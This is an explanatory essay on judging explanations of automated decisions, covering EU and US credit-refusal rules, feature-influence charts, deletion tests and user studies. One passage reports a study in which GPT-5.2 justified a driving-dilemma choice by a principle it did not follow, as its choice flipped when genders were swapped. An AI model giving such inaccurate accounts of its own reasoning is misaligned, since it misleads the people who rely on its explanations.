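A bank can avoid the problem by sending both letters. Together they cover the procedure, the applicant's own data and a change that would have reversed the decision, and they fit on a page. They don't include a justification for deducting four points for a missed payment. The Court did not require one, although it said that people need to understand the reasons for a decision before they can contest it. Applicants will at least know the rule if they want to argue that it is unfair.

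Under the Court's ruling, the bank cannot refuse outright on the ground that its formula is a trade secret. It has to give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores that the Austrian expert wanted. The Court also held that the GDPR does not permit a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access wherever it would reveal a business secret.

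### Article 86 of the AI Act

A newer right covers decisions that a person helps to make. Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, somebody affected by a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, must provide them. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of certain high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, has legal or similarly significant effects, and in the person's view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes systems for credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

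Suppose a clerk at the bank makes the final decision after seeing the applicant's score. Explaining the "role of the AI system" then means giving a how-explanation of the bank's whole procedure, including whether the clerk may overrule the score and whether he considered doing so. An applicant who expected a person to look at her case needs this information. The "main elements of the decision" could mean the terms that add up to her score, the factors that separated her from people who got loans, or both. Article 86 does not mention a foil, so the bank should state which foil it chose.

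It is not obvious when she can start using this right. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that, an amending law came into force, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the amendment kept 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date but postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Those sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements for such systems, and the obligations of the companies that make and use them.

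Article 86 is not in those sections, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a credit-scoring system high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that it need not give Article 86 explanations before then. An applicant could answer that the legislators postponed three sections but not this right. Anyone who has to rely on either date should check the amended Article 113, which governs when each part of the Act applies. The GDPR already covers refusals that a bank makes entirely by machine.

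### Credit refusals in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to notify applicants they refuse, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and to tell them either the principal reasons or that they have a right to ask for them. Regulation B implements the Act, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes the official commentary on these notices, *Comment for 1002.9*. The details here follow the August 2026 version.

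The commentary requires a lender to disclose a principal reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is obscure, and gives the age of the applicant's car as an example. The reasons must also describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, which makes some explanation software risky. The conditional version of SHAP can attribute part of a decision to an input that the model ignores, so a lender that copied its reasons from a SHAP chart might cite a factor it had never scored.

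But the lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", and may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, published in Consumer Compliance Outlook, quotes the legislative history of the 1976 amendments, which said that consumers would benefit from knowing that the reason was "their short residence in the area". The commentary allows lenders to leave out "short". An applicant can guess that her savings were too low, but if the notice says "number of credit cards", she may not know whether she has too many or too few.

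In this commentary, "how or why" has its everyday meaning. The notice it permits is neither a how-explanation nor a why-explanation as defined here, because it describes no process and gives no foil. It lists features, as a feature-influence chart does, but omits the size and direction of each feature's influence and the reference group.

The lender still needs a reference group before it can pick the reasons. The commentary describes two acceptable methods for credit-scoring systems. Both look for the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average, which can be the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark or the average for all applicants.

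If the bank operated in the United States and gave two reasons, the refused applicant could receive either of these notices:

| Comparison group | Her points below the group's average | Principal reasons in the notice |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | Savings 3, income 2 | Savings; income |
| Applicants just above the line | Missed payments 4, savings 1.5 | Missed payments; savings |

Both notices explain the same refusal, based on the same formula and application, and the commentary permits both. The first leaves out the missed payment, although she would have got the loan if she had not missed that payment. It cites her income, although with the average applicant's €50,000 she would have scored only 9, too low for the loan. The second notice cites the missed payment first, but it also cites her savings, and raising those to the group's average would not have got her the loan either.

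A lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, but this rule protects the applicant less than it could because which factors count as principal depends on the method. Her missed payment is a principal reason in one comparison and a point in her favour in the other. The commentary does not tell lenders to name the comparison group in the notice, so she has no way of knowing that there were two possible lists of reasons, or which one she received.

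A lender that wants its notice to work as a why-explanation should choose the comparison with people just above the line, as the second letter does. The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either official one. For the loan formula, an interventional Shapley chart qualifies easily, since its bars are exactly the differences in the table. It is harder to say what qualifies for a neural network, because the official methods assume that each factor earns its own points, as in a traditional scorecard, and a network might not score factors separately. In that case, a lender can still calculate Shapley values but has no official list of reasons to compare them with. A counterfactual method has a problem even with the loan formula. The smallest change that would have got the applicant her loan was in her income alone or in her savings alone,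 depending on how the bank measured the size of a change. Neither answer matches a two-item list, and a notice that cited only income would share no reasons with the list from the second comparison.

The bank could explain some refusals without a comparison. If it automatically refused anyone who had been bankrupt, it would have to cite the bankruptcy. If it scored applications first and had a person review those that passed, it would have to give reasons from the stage the applicant failed. An applicant who passed the scoring but failed the review should therefore be told what the reviewer objected to, even if the scoring formula had used the same facts.

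The commentary advises against giving more than four reasons, because a longer list is unlikely to help the applicant, but it does not stop a lender from explaining the reasons it gives. The second notice would become a usable why-explanation if the lender added this under the first item: "You missed one payment. Applicants we narrowly accepted had missed none, and we would have accepted you too if you hadn't missed one."

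## Judging the quality of an explanation

How well "because you missed a payment" explains the refusal depends on whether the applicant is comparing herself with her friend or with her sister. The usefulness of her own sum likewise depends on what she wants to know. It is all she needs to check the bank's arithmetic, but it doesn't help her decide whether counting missed payments is fair.

Developers still often recommend their methods for general virtues. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, count over 100 methods for generating counterfactuals, whose developers describe the results as plausible, short, varied, easy to act on or close to the original case. Few of them check whether people benefit. They cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, only 21% of which included any user testing. Even a real virtue like closeness suits only some questions.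 For the applicant to Bank A, the closest change was €15,000 more income, which doesn't help her if she can only save. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, quote a similar complaint that developers base benchmarks on the properties their own methods optimise, then use them to judge rival methods, even ones built for a different purpose.

### Tests for each kind of explanation

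A how-explanation should pass three tests:

- *Faithfulness*: did each step in the explanation really take place?
- *Completeness*: do the steps lead all the way to the output, with nothing missing? An account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku named Austin would be faithful but incomplete if it left out the shortcut that ran alongside the two main steps.
- *Prediction under intervention*: if somebody changes a part of the model, does the output change as the explanation implies?

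The bank can run the last test on a copy of its program. If an engineer cuts the deduction for a missed payment from four points to two, the applicant's sum implies a new score of 8 + 3 − 2 = 9, and the program gives 9.

A why-explanation needs different tests. The first is to change the features the explanation cites to the foil's values and check whether the model then produces that foil. If an applicant who was refused a loan asks why she did not get one at 4% interest, the foil is a loan at 4%. An explanation fails this test if the changes get her a loan at 9%, even though they reverse the refusal.

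The tester should then look for rival differences that the explanation left out. The applicant would have got the loan with either her neighbour's income or his payment record, so an answer that cites only his income passes the first test. Leaving out his payment record is still a fault if the letter implies that only income could have changed the result, or if she would obviously want to know about the record, as with the man who lost points for his district. To find rivals, the tester can change the uncited features one at a time, then in pairs, and list the changes that produce the foil.

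### Scoring the loan chart

The table scores the applicant's two feature-influence charts against three questions. The bars are for income, savings and missed payments, in that order.

| Question | Compared with all applicants: −2, −3, +4 | Compared with applicants just above the line: +1, −1.5, −4 |
|---|---|---|
| How did the formula arrive at 7? | Fails. The bars add up, but they are not the formula's steps. | Fails for the same reason. |
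| Why 7 rather than the group's average score? | Passes. The bars sum to −1, and 7 − 8 = −1. | Passes. The bars sum to −4.5, and 7 − 11.5 = −4.5. |
| Why refused rather than approved? | Fails. It counts the missed payment in her favour. | Passes for the missed payment, which is enough to reverse the refusal. |

The numbers in the all-applicants chart add up correctly, but this is only weak support for it as a how-explanation, because countless sets of three numbers sum to −1. The chart would mislead a reader who took the +4 for a step in the calculation. They would expect the score to fall from 7 to 5 when the engineer halves the points for missed payments, but it rises to 9.

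The chart correctly answers "Why refused rather than approved?" only for her savings. She would have got the loan with the average applicant's savings but not with the average applicant's income, and the chart shows her missed payment as an advantage.

A common check, the *deletion test*, would not catch this. The tester replaces features with supposedly neutral values and measures how the output changes. If a bar is right, replacing its feature should change the score by the same amount in the opposite direction. Replacing the applicant's features one at a time with the averages for all applicants changes her score by +2, +3 and −4. These are exactly the chart's bars with their signs reversed, so the chart passes.

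The other chart also passes. When the tester uses the averages of applicants just above the line, the changes are −1, +1.5 and +4, which again match the chart's bars with the signs reversed. Both charts pass, even though one counts the missed payment in her favor and the other counts it against her, because each test used the same reference group as its chart. If the tester checks the all-applicants chart with the other group's averages, the chart has the wrong direction for both income and missed payments. Since the result depends on the foil, the tester has to choose replacement values that match the question. To explain a refusal, those values should come from people who got loans.

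### Deletion tests in practice

Researchers usually run deletion tests on photographs. They replace the pixels that an explanation ranks highest and measure how fast the model's score for its answer falls. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran these tests on more than 15 feature-influence methods, using over 2,000 images. They varied only the replacement, with options such as noise, a single colour or a scrambled version of the surrounding area. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement, so a developer could make a method look good by choosing a replacement that suits it.

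They prove that this can happen even with a linear model. If the test sets features to zero, methods that use a feature's value as well as its weight, such as Integrated Gradients, score best. If the test adds random noise instead, plain slopes do best. In the loan formula, setting each of the applicant's inputs to zero changes her score by 8 points for income, 4 for missed payments and 3 for savings. Adding the same amount to each input changes the score in proportion to the weights, which are 4 for missed payments, 3 for savings and 2 for income, so income drops from first place to last.

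An *insertion test* works in the opposite direction, starting from a blank image and adding the highest-ranked pixels. Its rankings were more stable, but Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the score came from images unlike anything the model normally sees. *AttributionLab* (2023) demonstrates the problem in controlled settings where the researchers knew which pixels were important. When a model reacted to the strangeness of an altered image rather than to the loss of important pixels, the tests agreed much less with the known answer.

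Picard and colleagues suggest giving each model its own replacement image, one that leaves the last layer before the output inactive. This removes more information without making the picture as strange. However, the replacement is still a foil, or comparison case. It suits the question "Why a beetle rather than nothing in particular?", but to answer "Why a beetle rather than a spider?" the tester needs an image of a spider.

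*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of the properties researchers want explanations to have, also warns that the replacement values strongly affect the result. It adds that some tests check only for unimportant features that the explanation marks as important, while others check only for important features that it misses. The first kind of test cannot detect a rival difference that a why-explanation left out.

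### Predicting what the model will do

Simulatability measures what a reader can do with an explanation. The reader sees a case, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the output for a related case. Some readers would predict well without any explanation, so Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure how much of the possible improvement it delivers:

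gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the gain is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%. A gain of 100% means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanation misled people.

Mayne and colleagues applied this to the self-explanations of 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained their answers. Five other language models then predicted their answers for cases that differed in at most two features. The self-explanations improved the predictions for every model, with gains of 11% to 37%. But in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, an explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one such case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women. It said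 it was following a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

The result depends on which related cases the tester chooses. Mayne and colleagues warn against altered cases that make no medical sense, and against cases so different that the reader has to guess what else the model has learned. They took their cases from real datasets. They also argue against changing only one feature at a time, because such a test can't show whether an explanation captures how features work together.

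Predictions can also improve for reasons that have little to do with the model. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used questions about short passages of text and had GPT-5-mini predict how three smaller models would answer a second question about the same passage. Different kinds of explanation raised its accuracy by very different amounts:

| Explanation of the first answer | Rise in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points |
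|---|---|
| Reasoning the model wrote before answering | 18 to 24 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 10 to 17 |
| Explanation the model wrote after answering | 3 to 4 |
| The most influential word or word fragment | −1 to 1 |

The written reasoning scores highest by far, but much of its benefit seems to come from information about the passage, which would help somebody predict any competent model. When GPT-5-mini was given the reasoning of one model, Llama, its accuracy rose by 24 points at predicting Llama's own answers and by 18 points on average at predicting the other models' answers. A high score therefore does not show that the written reasoning describes how Llama reached its answer.

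The newest of these results, from August 2026, concerns tools that look inside a model. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, first built an automated system called CHIVE to find out what makes language models behave unexpectedly. It works in four steps:

1. It collects 30 responses from a model to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations.
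2. Another model picks out a surprising behaviour.
3. An AI agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A separate model judges how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Google's model Gemma misdescribed the range of numbers that a short piece of code could return. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses when the code's two parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The parameter names are a well-tested why-explanation of the mistake, with the correct description as the foil.

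Karvonen and colleagues then had Claude Opus 4.8 predict whether particular edits to a prompt would change a behaviour. Claude saw either the conversation alone or the conversation with output from one of three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features. None of the tools improved its predictions or those of two other predictor models. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. One tool's output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

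This is evidence against using these tools for why-explanations, but it does not settle whether they are useful for how-explanations. Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as "a behavioral claim testable by counterfactual experiments" and exclude accounts of a model's internal computation. They also barred the predictor from changing anything inside the model, because that would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The causal tests that support the Dallas and Austin account depend on such changes.

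Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. The models improved and did about as well as Opus 4.8, which saw only the conversation. But a model trained on the same data about a different model predicted that model as well as it predicted itself. Mayne and colleagues, however, found that models' explanations of their own answers were more useful than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, and they take this as a sign of self-knowledge. The two results come from different tasks, and Karvonen and colleagues ran their comparison on only two small models, so it remains unclear how much a model's self-explanation draws on knowledge that an observer lacks.

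### Confidence, satisfaction and understanding

In most of these experiments, one language model read the explanations of another. Hong and Roth (2026) also tested 28 people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* The participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and predicted its answer to a follow-up question. When they also saw GPT-4's explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

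The explanations changed people's accuracy by between −2 and +6 percentage points, depending on the type of follow-up question. People did well when the explanation included a rule that they could apply to the new question. Some went wrong because they relied on a convincing detail that was irrelevant to GPT-4's next answer. Language models that did the same task improved far more than people. On the questions that people answered, a language model made the same prediction as they did only about 60% of the time, not much above the 50% expected by chance for a yes-or-no question. A bank should therefore not assume that a letter works for customers because it works for a language model.

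Warren, Keane and Byrne found a related gap between satisfaction and understanding. They asked 127 people to predict whether an app would judge somebody over the alcohol limit for driving. The app based its decision on the units drunk, the person's weight and sex, how long they had been drinking, and whether they had eaten. Participants predicted the app's decision in 40 cases with feedback, then in 40 new cases without it. During the first 40, one group read counterfactual explanations, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. Another group read causal explanations, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units." A control group read only the result.

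| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.83 | 26.15 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.79 | 20.21 |
| Result only | 59.0% | 25.86 | 23.12 |

Half of the people in the cases were over the limit, so always answering "over" would have been right 50% of the time. Readers of counterfactuals predicted significantly better than the control group, but not significantly better than readers of causal explanations. Yet they were significantly more satisfied than the causal group and trusted the app more. Someone who measured only satisfaction would have concluded that the counterfactuals were much better explanations.

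The experiment did not compare why-explanations with how-explanations. "Because he drank 4 units" describes no calculation and names no foil, so its readers may have been dissatisfied simply because it told them so little. Whichever explanation they read, participants improved between the two sets of cases on the two features with only two possible values (sex and whether the person had eaten) but not on the three numerical features. An experiment on loans could therefore get a better result with "a missed payment" as its example than with "€10,000 more in savings".

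Warren and colleagues also describe a study of a blood-sugar app, with results that are more worrying for anyone who judges explanations by user satisfaction. People who received contrastive rules were more confident than the control group that they understood the app, but they were no better at predicting what it would do, and they tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong.

### When explanations agree

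Nobody has an answer key for most explanations of complex models, so Schuster and Boge propose testing whether explanations are consistent. They set out two criteria:

- *Explanatory robustness*: different methods with the same goal should give the same explanation for the same case, and different explanations for different cases.
- *Explanation method robustness*: a single method should give similar explanations for similar cases, and different explanations for different cases.

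The same criteria apply to explanations of whole models. In symbols, if z₁ and z₂ are two cases with their outputs, and X(z) is the explanation that a method gives for z, the criterion for a single method requires that

if d′(z₁, z₂) < ε, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ

if d′(z₁, z₂) > ε′, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) > δ′

Here d′ measures how far apart the cases are, d measures how far apart the explanations are, and the other symbols are limits the tester chooses to suit the context. Schuster and Boge also offer a weaker version of the second line, because different cases should sometimes get the same explanation.

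The second requirement is less familiar, and checking it reveals serious faults. Schuster and Boge cite a study in which several kinds of heatmap looked very similar whether the network was trained or had random weights. The Shapley charts fail the corresponding test for whole models because they are identical for "1 only if A and B" and for a weighted sum.

Schuster and Boge want testers to apply the single-method criterion first, and then compare methods that have the same goal. Their examples of goals are explaining a whole system and explaining one decision, but the loan charts show that these categories are too broad. Both charts explain the same decision, but they differ on the missed payment because they use different reference groups. That difference is no reason to distrust either chart, so two methods should count as having the same goal only if they also have the same foil.

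Agreement does not make explanations correct either, as Schuster and Boge acknowledge. Three programs that all compared the applicant with the average applicant would give the same explanation, that her missed payment had helped her. Schuster and Boge's paper is purely conceptual, and they leave open how strongly meeting both criteria correlates with being correct.

### Whether usefulness is enough

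If people want explanations in order to do something with them, the simplest approach may be to judge explanations only by how much they help. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth roughly treat an explanation as useful insofar as it helps somebody predict the model. This approach has the advantage of putting charts, sentences and written reasoning on a common scale without requiring anyone to know the true process. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, whereas anyone with access to the model can check a prediction. Mayne and colleagues go further and treat predictive value as the test of faithfulness.

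One problem is that a false explanation can be useful. Suppose the bank told the applicant that it refuses everyone with less than €30,000 in savings. If she then saved €20,000 more, she would score 13 and get the loan. The explanation would have helped her, but the bank has no such rule, and she would have saved twice as much as she needed to.

A true explanation can score badly. "With no missed payment, you would have got the loan" is a correct answer to an applicant who asks why the bank refused her. But it would hardly help her predict the decisions for people with other incomes, so it would score close to zero on a simulatability test made up of such cases. The full formula would get a perfect score on the same test, even if it were too long for her to work out the reason for her refusal from it.

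A defender of usefulness can fairly reply that these tests measured the wrong use. The applicant wanted to know the least she had to save, or what had separated her from her friend, and a test of that would have given the right result. But the tester then has to choose the question before measuring usefulness. Truth also matters again, because somebody who asks how the model works, perhaps to predict what it will do in a new situation or to challenge the bank in court, can't safely use a false answer. In their study with people, Hong and Roth caution that explanations can improve predictions while being persuasive rather than diagnostic.

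### A list of failures to look for

*Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) sorts failures by whether they come from the system or from the user's response to it. The examples here apply its categories to loans.

| Failure | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | System | The letter cites a factor that the formula ignores, or explains a mistaken score as if it were right. |
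| Competing | System | One letter suggests both staying in the same job and moving to a better-paid one. |
| Unstable | System | Two applicants with almost the same figures and result get different reasons. |
| Incompatible | System | LIME and SHAP rank the same applicant's features differently. |
| Mismatched | User | An applicant who asks about her sister receives the sum for her own score. |
| Counterintuitive | User | A loan officer rejects a correct explanation because it contradicts his experience. |
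| Biased inference | User | An applicant believes a letter because it is long. |

Bove and colleagues point out that apparent faults in an explanation can come from the model. Explanations for similar cases may differ because the model's behavior changes abruptly between them, and a counterintuitive explanation may reveal a fault in the model.

They argue that developers should assess faithfulness first, partly because they can do so without users. But the deletion test could not find the fault in the all-applicants chart, because the test did not include the applicant's question. Developers therefore have to check for a mismatch first, and they can't rely on users to complain about one. Bove and colleagues describe a mismatch as an explanation whose format is not what the user expected, but an applicant who asks why the bank refused her may think a chart of influences is exactly what she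 asked for.

### A protocol

Somebody who has to judge an explanation can take these steps in order:

1. **Write down the question.** Record the output, the foil if there is one, and what the reader wants to do with the answer. If the reader wants a justification, none of the tests on the model can supply it.
2. **Check the output.** Make sure that the input data are right and that the model ran as intended. Otherwise the explanation needs to be about the error.
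3. **Test the explanation on the model.** For a how-explanation, check the steps, look for missing ones and change a part. For a why-explanation, switch the cited features to the foil's values and search for rivals. For a feature-influence chart, take the replacement values from cases that had the foil as their outcome.
4. **Repeat it.** Run the method again, try it on a nearly identical case, and compare it with another method that answers the same question. Investigate any disagreement, but do not count agreement as proof.
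5. **Test readers.** Compare people who have the explanation with people who don't. Ask them to predict new outputs that matter for the question in step 1. Include questions that the explanation leaves open, as Xuan and colleagues did, and give "can't tell from the explanation" as an option.
6. **Ask about satisfaction and trust.** Report these separately, and do not let them make up for a failure in an earlier step.

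These steps would not show whether users can tell a how-explanation from a why-explanation or a justification. For that, researchers could run an experiment about a bank that uses a neural network. They would give each participant one of three letters about the same refusal, then ask everyone whether the same three statements are true, false or impossible to tell from the letter. All three statements would be true of the invented bank, but each letter would support only one:

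| Letter | "The effect of her income depended on her other figures." | "A clean payment record would have got her the loan." | "Borrowers who miss payments are more likely to default." |
|---|---|---|---|
| How: the program combined her figures into one score, and the effect of each depended on the others. | True | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| Why: with no missed payment and the same income and savings, she would have got the loan. | Can't tell | True | Can't tell |
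| Justification: in the bank's records, people who had missed a payment defaulted more often. | Can't tell | Can't tell | True |

For each statement, the researchers would take the share of people who answered "true" after reading the letter that supports it, and subtract the share who answered "true" after reading either of the other two. A difference of 1 would mean that people told the kinds apart perfectly, and 0 that they couldn't tell them apart at all. The wrong answers would show which kinds they confused. Some people would accept the statement about default because it sounds plausible, so another group should judge the statements without reading any letter.

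Another group would see a feature-influence chart with a bar of −4 for missed payments, and half of them would also see a heading that names the question and the reference group. The researchers would show this group an additional statement, "The program subtracted four points for her missed payment." Anyone who accepted it would be reading the bar as a how-explanation, while anyone who accepted the statement about a clean payment record would be reading the bar as a why-explanation. The second reading is also unjustified for a neural network until somebody runs the network again. If the heading works, fewer of the people who see it should make either mistake.

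Participants might pass the first part just by matching words, so at the end they would each see all three letters and choose one for each of three people. These are an engineer who wants to know how the program handles the figures, an applicant who wants to know what would have changed her result, and a journalist who wants to know whether the bank's rule is fair. Warren and colleagues calculated that they needed 126 participants in three groups for a 90% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. This experiment has six groups, so it would need many more.
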